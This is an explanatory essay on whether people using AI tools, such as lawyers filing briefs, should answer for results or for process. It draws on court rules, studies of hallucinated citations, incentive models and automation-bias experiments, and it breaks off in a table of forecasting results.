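# Holding people accountable for the results or for the process of AI-assisted work

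## What it means to answer for a result or for a method

Accountability at work means that a person may have to explain or justify what they did to somebody who can reward or punish them for it. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers break this into several questions: who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences. AI tools have made "for what" an open question again. A lawyer, researcher, student or programmer who hands in work that a language model helped to produce can be held to output accountability, which means answering for the work itself, such as whether a cited case exists or the code runs, however the work was made. They can instead answer for how they made it, for example by declaring their use of AI, keeping records or avoiding certain tools, which is called process accountability.

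The distinction between process and outcome accountability is older than language models. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), which covers managers and employees in general, defines pure process accountability as answering for one's efforts with minimal regard for the results, and pure outcome accountability as answering for results with minimal regard for the method. Most real systems mix the two. Defenders of process rules argue that employees control whether they follow good practice but often do not control how things turn out, so judging them by results rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky. Defenders of outcome rules reply that process rules turn into what sceptics call "cosmetic compliance", in which people go through the approved steps and point to them when the work fails. People can game results too. Tetlock and Mellers recall division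 managers at the food company H. J. Heinz whose bonuses depended on earnings rising every year. The managers delivered the rise by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at a cost to the firm.

The argument that results depend partly on luck is much weaker when the result is a citation. An intelligence analyst, the kind of worker Tetlock and Mellers have in mind, can reason well and still be wrong about a coup. But a court case either exists or doesn't before the lawyer files anything, and the lawyer can usually look it up. The worry that following a process becomes a ritual still applies, because a lawyer can tick a box marked "checked" faster than they can look up the case.

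### Why there is something to check

Verification means checking a claim in AI output against an independent source before relying on it. The Federal Court of Australia, in its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), warns that a generative tool may confirm its own inaccurate information, so asking the same chatbot to check a claim does not verify it. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, in *Use of artificial intelligence in IRB proceedings* (2026), accepts legal databases and official websites as reliable sources, but not any AI-generated summaries found in them.

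The best-known error that verification catches is the fabricated reference, a citation to a case, paper or quotation that does not exist. Usually a language model has invented it, and many writers call it a hallucinated citation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such inventions to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to produce text like the text it has seen. This works well for things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but not for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, there is little to distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts after pretraining should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text, so if a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get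 at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so guessing can only help the score.

Legal citations follow a predictable format, but the volume and page number of a court decision are arbitrary, like a person's birthday. A model can therefore format a citation correctly but get the case wrong, and a reader can't detect the error from the citation alone.

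How often AI models give false citations depends heavily on the model and on whether it can search. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting prompts and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. Around 25% were false for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer results differ by field. On Thai statutes, *NitiBench+* (2026) puts the share of invented sections at 0.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra answering from memory, and at or near zero for the leading proprietary models with a search tool. In medicine, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to supply a missing reference, and five models released in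 2026 fabricated one 35.3% of the time.

A reference can also be real and still wrong. Topaz and colleagues found that even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was right only about half the time, typically because the model kept the first author and invented the others. Liu and colleagues sort the errors they found in court filings into five kinds: the case does not exist, the name and the citation number belong to different cases, the page is wrong, the quotation is altered, or the case does not support the point. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested the last kind, which is the hardest. Demir gave six mostly inexpensive language models passages from court opinions and asked them to choose the cited case's holding, the point of law it decided, from several options. In 1,670 items, he removed the right holding, so the correct choice was "none of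 these". The models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Of 2,203 court matters that Demir cites from a public tracker of AI hallucinations, 933 involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Confirming that a case exists takes a minute, but checking for this error requires reading the case.

People do not reliably do either, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, uses a definition from Mosier and colleagues, who describe automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguish two resulting errors. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following the aid's wrong instruction although other information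 contradicts it, as when a lawyer searches for a case, finds nothing, and cites it anyway because the chatbot's answer sounded certain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and in at least one large experiment people corrected fewer AI errors when correcting took extra effort. The design of accountability rules may therefore affect how strong the bias is.

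### One brief under five rules

Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for cases to cite and puts the 20 it suggests into a brief. Courts have punished lawyers for briefs like this since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, but penalizing the lawyer is only one possible rule.

A penalty for false citations lets the author work in any way and applies if one of the 20 citations turns out to be false. Canada's Federal Court states the underlying principle in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), which says that whoever signs a document is responsible for its accuracy.

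A disclosure rule requires authors to say whether, and sometimes how, they used AI. The same Canadian notice gives a model sentence for the first paragraph, stating that AI generated the content of paragraphs 20 to 30. An author can truthfully include that sentence without having read any of the cases cited.

Certification is a signed statement that something is true of the work. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), which adopts the text of the state's Supreme Court, requires an author who used AI to verify in the body of the submissions that all citations exist, are accurate and are relevant, and the author may not use an AI tool alone to do this. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada combines a declaration and a certificate in one short statement. The first sentence discloses the use of AI, and the second has a blank for the name of the person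 who reviewed and verified the content.

A process log is a record of how somebody did the work, such as version history, keystrokes, prompts, or the actions of an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input). A log for the brief might list the database, the date and the passage the author read for each of the 20 cases. Courts rarely require that much detail for briefs. In New South Wales, though, an expert witness with permission to use AI must keep a record of that use, such as the prompts, and attach it to the report.

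Finally, a tool restriction bans all AI, or only unapproved AI, for some or all of the task. Our author would have to find the 20 cases some other way. New South Wales allows AI for written submissions but bans using it to generate the content of affidavits.

The rules lead to different judgments when the care taken and the result do not match. An author might check none of the 20 citations and happen to have no errors, or check all 20 and still miss a wrong one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case that begins on that page of that volume is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Someone who confirms the number without checking the name will miss the error.

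| Rule | Checks nothing, all 20 cases are real | Checks all 20, one false case slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for false citations | No breach | Breach, unless the rule excuses careful mistakes |
| Declaration of AI use | No breach if declared | No breach if declared |
| Certificate that every case exists | True statement, made blind | False statement, made in good faith |
| Log of checks | Breach | No breach |
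| Ban on the tool | Breach | Breach |

### Timing, fault and proof

Some rules take effect before anyone relies on the brief, and others only afterwards. A ban, a declaration and a certificate bind the author by the time of filing. A penalty comes later, and only if somebody finds the error, so its effect depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that a person who can act on an error, or on a breach of a rule, finds it. A log belongs partly to both groups, since the author writes it during the work but a court will probably read it only once something has gone wrong. Timing also determines who checks the brief. Liu and colleagues observe that when filers do not verify their work, the job passes to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges.

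Under strict liability, an author is liable for a false citation however careful they were, while under a fault standard they are liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, which follows the wording of the American federal rule on signing court papers, sets a fault standard. The signer certifies the paper's contents to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Whether an inquiry was reasonable is judged objectively. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Comm. Enterprises*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal rule, as it then stood, applied that test even to clients who sign papers alongside their lawyers, so an honest belief was not enough if a reasonable person would have looked further. A certificate that simply reads "every authority cited here exists" has no qualification about reasonable inquiry.

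The choice most affects people who represent themselves in court. They often lack subscriptions to commercial legal databases, and the free ones have gaps. In a test set that Liu and colleagues built, 132 genuine citations returned no results in CourtListener, a free archive of American opinions. Someone who finds nothing there cannot tell whether the case was invented or is just missing from the archive.

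A duty about method is enforced largely through the result, so it can be hard to distinguish from output accountability. "You must check your citations," for example, is a process duty because it concerns conduct. But a judge does not watch the lawyer work, so the usual proof that nobody checked is a citation to a case that does not exist, which even a quick check would have exposed.

A false case is strong evidence that nobody checked the citations, but 20 real cases don't show that anybody did. At GPT-5.1's 6.57% rate of false citations, an author who checks nothing would still file a 20-citation brief with no false cases about 26% of the time. At 1.23% the figure is 78%, and if the 0.2% rate for Thai statutes carried over to case law, it would be 96%. These figures assume, for simplicity, that each citation is equally likely to be false, independently of the others. As models improve,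 false cases, the standard proof of carelessness, will become rarer whether or not lawyers become more careful. Subtler errors are weaker evidence of carelessness, because a brief that misdescribes a real case looks much the same whether the lawyer misunderstood the case or never opened it.

### What else the rules are for

These rules have aims besides verification, and for some of them another aim is the main one. Canada's Federal Court says the primary purpose of its declaration is to notify the other parties and the court, and it urges checking under a separate heading. A warning may usefully lead readers to check the work, but that is different from making the author check it.

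Fairness is another aim. The Canadian court explains that its notice covers everyone because lawyers already owe it professional duties that self-represented people do not, and it would be unfair to place AI-related duties only on self-represented people. When schools and universities ban AI, the reason is often learning, since a student who lets a model find sources has not practised finding them, even if every source is real. Many restrictions on tools are meant to protect confidentiality. New South Wales bars lawyers from entering suppressed or subpoenaed material into an AI program unless they are satisfied that it will stay in a controlled environment and will not be used to train a model. Courts also want testimony in a witness's own words, which is why the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada forbids applicants to have AI draft or rewrite their own story. The Federal Court of Australia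 also uses disclosures as information for reviewing its own policy.

A rule can serve any of these aims well without changing how much people check. The question for each mechanism is therefore whether it makes people verify AI output before they rely on it. Counts of fabricated references are only indirect evidence of this. Of the 2,203 matters in the tracker that Demir cites, 1,264 date from 2026, but that rise could reflect more lawyers and litigants using AI, more opponents and judges looking for errors, or less care. A fall would be just as ambiguous, because models with search invent fewer references. The most direct evidence comes from settings where somebody can observe whether a person opened the source, or can plant an error and see who catches it.

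## When checking AI output pays: the incentives under each rule

One way to judge whether a rule makes people check AI output is to calculate what skipping the check would cost them. The calculation here assumes that the 20-case brief's author cares only about their own time and money. Real authors also care about their clients and about getting things right, so it understates how much they check. It still shows whether each rule encourages or discourages checking, and how that incentive changes as models improve. The dollar figures are illustrative.

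### A penalty for false citations

Checking the brief costs the author C, mostly in time. An unchecked draft has a probability q of containing an error that checking would catch. The detection probability is d, and if somebody finds the error the author loses S, which includes fines, lost fees and damage to their reputation. Skipping the check therefore costs q × d × S on average, and checking pays if

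q × d × S > C

Errors that even a careful check would miss cost the author the same either way, so they drop out.

If C is $400, q is 0.1 and d is 0.3, an author who skips the check loses S in 3% of briefs, so S must exceed about $13,300 to make checking worthwhile. Better AI weakens the incentive to check. If a better model cuts q to 0.02, S must exceed about $66,700. Checking still costs $400, because the author has to look up all 20 cases to find out whether any is false, but it now catches an error in one brief in 50 instead of one in ten.

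For an unchecked 20-case brief, the threshold for S is about $1,800 at the error rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, and about $6,100 at the rate for the best GPT-4o release. At the much lower rate for Thai statutes, it would be about $34,000.

A court that does not want to raise S can raise d instead. If software looked up every citation on filing and raised d to 0.9, the threshold at q = 0.02 would fall from $66,700 to about $22,200. Cheaper checking would also lower the threshold, to about $6,700 at C = $40 with d unchanged.

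Checking less is sometimes better. At q = 0.02, authors spend $20,000 on checking for every error they catch, which is wasteful if a false case does less than $20,000 of harm. If each false case does $30,000 of harm to other people, a $400 check prevents $600 of harm on average and is worth doing. But an author who pays for the harm only when somebody finds the error expects to lose $180 by skipping the check, and so skips it.

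### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether better AI lowers human effort. In his model, a worker can follow the AI's signal or make an effort to find the right answer, and makes the effort only when the signal leaves enough doubt. A more precise AI leaves that much doubt less often. Over some range of precision, the worker's lost effort outweighs the gain from a more precise AI, and the worker and AI together make worse decisions than they would with a less precise one.

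He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and told them how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the last 32 counted. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Everyone had the same bonus scheme, so comparing the 75% and 85% groups isolates the effect of q.

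Recruiters without AI spent 20.2 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds more, while those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those without AI. Recruiters followed the 85% AI roughly 74% of the time and the 75% AI roughly 53% of the time. Both results fit the prediction. The number of clicks fits it less well, because it did not differ significantly between the groups. Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application, so clicking was the closest thing in this experiment to opening a source.

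The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Recruiters without AI made the right decision 72.3% of the time. The 75% AI added about three percentage points and the 85% AI about two, and the difference between them could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). That difference comes close to significance only on a ten-point scale that also counts the recruiters' confidence (p of 0.05 to 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim, from a popular account, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua's figures do not support the comparison with no AI.

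Inattention does not fully explain the result either. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right about 74% of the time. They would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, so they lost accuracy by overruling the AI when it was right. A recruiter cannot look up a candidate's mathematics score, so extra effort improves the guess only slightly, whereas a lawyer can usually find out whether a case exists by looking it up. The finding about time therefore probably applies to citations better than the finding about accuracy does. Dell’Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive, but he did not vary the bonus.

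### A log of checks

Suppose the court instead rejects any brief that arrives without a log of the author's checks. The author can check the cases and record it, at cost C, or invent the log, at a lower cost F. An auditor examines the log with probability a and exposes a fake with probability g, and the penalty for faking is P. Faking costs F + a × g × P on average, so real checking is cheaper if

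a × g × P > C − F

With F at $20, a at 0.05 and g at 0.5, P must exceed $15,200.

The error rate q no longer appears in the condition. An author who fakes a log risks the same penalty whether the 20 cases are real or not, so a better model does not weaken the incentive to check. The incentive now depends on whether the auditor can distinguish a real log from a fake one. If g falls to 0.1, P must exceed $76,000, and if g falls to zero, no penalty is large enough. If auditors also wrongly condemn a share h of honest logs, checking carries a risk too, and the condition becomes a × (g − h) × P > C − F. With h at 0.1, P must exceed $19,000. If auditors condemn honest and fake logs equally often, checking does not reduce the author's expected penalty. AI makes the condition harder to meet, because a model that can draft a brief can also draft 20 plausible log entries, which lowers both F and g.

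The timing of the audit also matters. If a court reads the log only after something has gone wrong, the probability of an audit changes from a fixed 5% to q × d, the chance that the brief contains an error and somebody finds it. The model's quality then matters again, as the last column shows.

| Chance of a catchable error (q) | Penalty needed for the error | Penalty needed for a fake log, random audits | Penalty needed for a fake log, audits only after an error surfaces |
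|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $13,300 | $15,200 | $25,300 |
| 0.02 | $66,700 | $15,200 | $126,700 |

Each column assumes that its penalty is the only one. An author who faked a log and also filed a false case would normally face both, so the last column overstates the penalty a court would need. But the fivefold increase remains. A log keeps its advantage as models improve only if somebody audits briefs in which nothing looks wrong.

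### When a log adds something to the result

Economists study this choice as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on the work of another (the agent) but cannot see how much effort the agent makes. The result depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, found that when the principal already sees the result, another, imperfect signal of effort is valuable if and only if it is informative, meaning that it reveals something about effort that the result does not. Formally, a signal y adds nothing to a result x if their joint probability can be written as k(x, y) × h(x; e), where e is effort. Only h depends on effort, and h does not contain y, so someone who knows x learns nothing more about e from y.

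One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. The machine can also break down because of a part he doesn't control. Knowing which part failed lets the principal write a better contract, one that pays the repairman more when the failure was outside his control.

In the brief, the result is whether any of the 20 cases turns out to be false. When q is low, a clean brief is weak evidence that someone checked the cases, so a log can add a lot of information, provided that auditors flag fake logs more often than honest ones. Otherwise, the log is uninformative in Holmström's sense and so has no value. Holmström also shows that a principal can save money by looking at the signal only after a bad result, or at random. Random checks work better when models are good, for the reason given in the table.

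His theorem assumes that the signal costs nothing, and it does not measure the signal's value. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends it to cases in which his mathematical method may fail. The most important limit here concerns risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring the agent brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk, because a contract based on the result can provide all the incentive needed. The author in this calculation is indifferent to risk. On that theory, the court could ignore logs and raise S to $66,700. But a real author would mind a small chance of losing that much, and many authors could not pay it. Both are reasons to want a log.

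### Authors who cannot pay or are never found out

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares making people pay for accidents with telling them in advance what precautions to take. He names four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. A penalty for false citations resembles liability, and a requirement to keep a log resembles regulation.

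His formal treatment, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how the second and third considerations weaken liability. For society, the best level of care x minimizes x + p(x) × h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. A party facing liability minimizes x + p(x) × d × min(h, y), where d is the chance of a suit and y is everything the party owns. If d is below one, or y is below h, the party takes too little care.

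Suppose a person representing themselves in court has $5,000 to lose. If q = 0.1 and d = 0.3, skipping the check costs them at most $150 on average, however large the official fine. If q = 0.02, the average loss is at most $100 even with certain detection, which is still less than the $400 cost of checking. A lawyer has more at stake, since a suspended licence can cost years of income. The log rule has the same ceiling on its penalty, but the court controls how often it audits. With $5,000 at risk and g at 0.5, auditing a little over 15% of briefs would make real checking the cheaper choice for this litigant.

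Regulation also has a weakness in Shavell's model, because the regulator knows the average risk but not each party's and so must set one standard for everyone. People who pose little risk then take more care than they should, while those who pose a lot take too little. A log rule has the same fault because the checking it requires doesn't depend on how often the tool makes errors, which is also why the rule keeps working as models improve. An author whose tool almost never invents a case must do the same $400 of checking as one who uses an old chatbot without search.

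Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is often best. The required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because liability will push the riskier parties to exceed it. The exception is when liability is so weak that it adds nothing. In the example, an author subject to both rules checks if q × d × S + a × g × P > C − F. With q at 0.02 and S at $20,000, the first term is $120, and the penalty for a fake log needs to exceed only $10,400. However, Shavell assumes that nobody can engage in the activity without meeting the standard. This rules out faked compliance, so it may make regulation look better than it is for AI-assisted work.

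### Checking what somebody measures

In practice, the author can do some of the checking and skip the rest. Suppose that confirming that the 20 cases exist costs $50 and reading them to see whether they support the argument costs $350. Half of the 10% risk comes from invented cases, which somebody detects half the time, and half from real cases that the brief misdescribes, which somebody detects a tenth of the time. The average detection probability is still 0.3. Confirming that the cases exist pays once S exceeds $2,000, but reading them pays only once S exceeds $70,000. Between those figures, the author confirms that every case exists but reads none. This includes a penalty of $13,400, which would be just enough to make the author do both checks if checking were all or nothing.

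*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) developed the general theory of this problem. When an agent has several tasks, an incentive affects how the agent divides their attention as well as how hard they work. The paper's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would draw effort away from curiosity and creative thinking. Another example is a contract for home remodelling. If the homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and these matter enough, the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his move from models of pay for performance to this broader view, in which firms also rely on many non-financial instruments.

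Penalizing invented cases can distort how authors divide their effort if looking up a case competes with reading it. Holmström and Milgrom show that if doing one task makes the other easier, the argument for rewarding the measured one becomes stronger. Looking up a case puts its text in front of the author, which makes reading it a little easier. But both tasks also compete for the author's time, and which effect is larger is an empirical question. The possible distortion therefore doesn't show that courts should stop penalizing invented cases.

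Logs can distort attention in the same way. An author judged by a log of which pages they opened has an incentive to open pages rather than read them, and can open twenty in a few minutes. One remedy in the theory is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A firm could have an assistant confirm that every case exists and hold the assistant strictly accountable for the result, while a lawyer reads the cases under lighter financial incentives and closer supervision.

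### Bans, declarations and certificates

Holmström and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by limiting what else the worker may do, and that such limits are common where performance is hard to assess. A ban on AI is such a limit. It removes the easy alternative to finding and reading cases, though it doesn't reward verification. For an author who secretly breaks the ban, a false case is riskier than it was before the ban, because it may expose the AI use as well as the error. That author has an extra reason to confirm that the cases exist, but little extra reason to read them.

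A declaration takes almost no effort and is the same whether or not the author checked, so it doesn't directly affect the decision to check. It can affect that decision indirectly if it leads opponents to look harder. If declared briefs had a detection probability of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the threshold at q = 0.02 would halve to about $33,300. That scrutiny would also give authors a reason not to declare.

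The effect of a certificate depends on its wording. If it reads "every case cited here exists", the statement is usually true even when the author signs without checking, and the added penalty applies only when somebody finds a false case. This wording has the same effect as a larger S, and that effect weakens as q falls. If it reads "I looked up every case", an author who did not look them up is lying, whatever the model's error rate. Some people dislike lying even when nobody will find out, which gives them a reason to check that does not depend on q. At q = 0.02 and S = $13,300, skipping the check costs the author about $80 on average, so avoiding the lie would have to be worth about $320 to them for checking to pay.

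### Blaming people who trusted a good tool

As models improve, penalties for errors also become harder to defend as fair. An author who skips the check is making a more reasonable bet at q = 0.02 than at q = 0.1, yet the penalty needed to deter them is five times as large.

People may already blame users of good systems too readily. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) put 60 engineering students in pairs. One student sorted factory items into intact and defective with the help of an alert system while the other watched. Each pair used two systems, one about as good as the student's own judgment and one much better. The study measured the human's share of responsibility as H(X|Y) / H(X), the fraction of the uncertainty about the person's choices that remains once the system's output is known. The share ranges from zero,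 for someone who always follows the system, to one, for someone whose choices are unrelated to it. A student who made the best use of each system would have a 69% share with the weaker one and a 12% share with the better one.

The students who did the sorting behaved much as the model predicted. They and the observers judged the systems' abilities similarly, but the observers gave too little weight to those abilities when they judged the other student's responsibility. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore hold users responsible for bad outcomes "when they rightly trusted the system". Similarly, in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognized that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

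The analogy with citations is imperfect because the students could not do the task well without the alert system and had nowhere to look up the answer, while someone writing a brief could have settled most doubts for $400. Blame also depends on what people expect of the user. Across three studies with 628 participants, *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) found that blame followed the violation of a norm, and that it made no difference whether a human or a machine had violated it. If a court has told everyone to look up their cases, a writer who didn't has broken a known rule, however good the model was.

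If the author does not bear the loss from an error, it falls on people who neither chose the tool nor saved any time by using it. An opponent may have spent hours searching for a case that does not exist, and a client may have lost an argument that rested on it. At q = 0.02, an author who never checks saves $20,000 for each brief that contains an error, and could often repay the damage and still come out ahead.

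This is a good argument for making the author repay the loss without any finding of blame, but repayment alone will not make people check. If the damage is $5,000 and the detection probability is 0.3, the author would repay an average of $30 per brief. To change the author's choice, a fine would have to be more than ten times the damage. If auditors rarely mistake an honest log for a fake, a heavy penalty for faking a log is easier to justify, because it falls on people who lied about checking.

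## Experiments on accountability and checking

The incentive calculation doesn't account for authors getting distracted, trusting machines and worrying about what others think of them. Experiments can show how much accountability changes behavior, although few resemble the 20-case brief. The closest are flight simulations in which a computer aid sometimes gives a wrong instruction while the right information is on the same screen.

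### Wrong instructions in a simulated cockpit

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes several of these simulations. Students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. A computer aid announced when a gauge had entered its red zone or the aircraft had passed a point on the map, and recommended which button to press. Skitka warned the students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Students could check an instruction just by looking at another part of the screen.

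In one study, half of 80 students worked with an aid and half without one. The aid missed six of 100 events. On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of those six, while students without it overlooked 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing the aid would have prevented these errors but caused more of other kinds.

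Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, and this belief had a correlation of 0.66 with following wrong instructions (commission errors). The students answered that question after the session, so relying on the aid may have led to the belief rather than the reverse. But if people do stop checking because they feel a machine has taken over the responsibility, making them responsible again should help.

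*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found some evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. In a simulated cockpit, people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show the bias. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) varied what people were accountable for. Participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, both of which include mistakes such as pressing the wrong button. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's theory that incentives draw effort toward whatever they reward. For example, a lawyer who is accountable only for filing on time has no added reason to look up cases.

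Accountability may matter more when the tool is less reliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable. The sample is small, but perhaps accountable students checked more when there were more errors to find, as the incentive calculation predicts.

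Professional pilots responded differently when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave them simulated flights with opportunities for the same errors. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported an internalized sense of accountability were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors.

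The researchers made that second comparison post hoc, and they could not assign pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may feel accountable and also check more, without one causing the other. Imposed accountability may have had no effect because pilots already answer to airlines, regulators and passengers, so an experimenter's demand adds little. The same could be true of lawyers who already answer to clients and courts. If so, results from students would overstate a new rule's effect on professionals.

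Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing how they had reached a decision were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A lawyer who fills in a log of checks from memory at the end of the day could make the same mistake without lying. An entry made at the time of the check, or one a database records automatically, avoids this problem.

### Telling people to verify

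Many practice notes simply tell authors to verify AI output. Skitka tested a similar instruction with 144 students on four simulated flights. The students formed 96 crews, 48 of one person and 48 of two. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Over the four flights, the automated aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

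The crews received one of three kinds of training. Skitka told crews with normal training that they could verify the aid's instructions on the gauges and map. Other crews were told that they must verify every instruction. The remaining crews were told the same, and also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

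| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told that they must verify, and taught about the errors | 2.59 |

Telling people to verify, showing the word "Verify" on the screen, and adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce commission errors. Teaching people about the errors reduced them by about a third compared with normal training. None of these measures significantly changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

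The study was too small to show that the instruction is useless. With about 32 crews in each training group, the fall from 3.84 to 3.31 could be chance, but a real effect of that size would usually have been missed. Skitka reports that error training also worked significantly better than the plain instruction, but that comparison looks less secure than the one with normal training. Judging by the spread of the scores, the gap of 0.72 between error training and the instruction is only about one and a half times its standard error (the size of difference that chance typically produces), while the gap of 1.25 between error training and normal training is about three times its standard error.

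Skitka describes no penalty for students who ignored the instruction, so the experiment tested telling people to check, not holding them accountable for checking. It is a fair comparison for a reminder in a practice note but a poor one for a certificate with a penalty for lying.

Learning about the errors might work better than an order to verify because it changes what people expect. They decide whether to check according to how likely they think an error is. Someone who thinks the aid is nearly always right sees little point in checking, even when told to. A course for lawyers could likewise show them a citation whose number belongs to a different case, instead of just telling them to be careful.

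Even the students who had learned about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions, though they were also steering throughout. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, finds that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Lawyers can usually set other work aside while they look up a case, so they may do better than the students, except perhaps when a deadline is close.

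### Answering for reasons or for results

Psychologists have also compared process and outcome accountability directly. They usually tell one group of participants that they will have to justify how they reached their judgments, and another group that only the accuracy of their judgments will count. The second condition, outcome accountability, is the closest equivalent to output accountability for a brief.

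Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, cite the work as evidence that outcome accountability dampens complex thinking. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, because it adds pressure without guidance on how to succeed. That objection is weaker for checking legal citations, because lawyers already know how to look up a case but may lack a reason to do it.

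De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each piece of information adds its own amount to the answer, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Confirming that 20 court cases exist is simpler than any task in these experiments. Deciding whether a case supports an argument is more like the complex tasks, because the meaning of a passage can depend on the facts of the case and the rest of the opinion.

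Chang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people. Participants estimated the probability of events such as Russia annexing more Ukrainian territory or North Korea testing a long-range missile. They could update their answers to each of the 137 questions until it closed. Everyone in the main experiment received the same 90-minute training in good forecasting practice. The researchers randomly assigned people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both equally, and to work alone or in teams.

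Half of the process score came from other forecasters, about 11 of whom rated each written justification for a forecast without knowing who wrote it. The other half was based on how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they put in their justifications, how many news links they clicked, and how many analytical comments they wrote. The researchers chose these measures because they had predicted accuracy in earlier years. Forecasters knew the general method but not the exact measures.

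| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | Comments that led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

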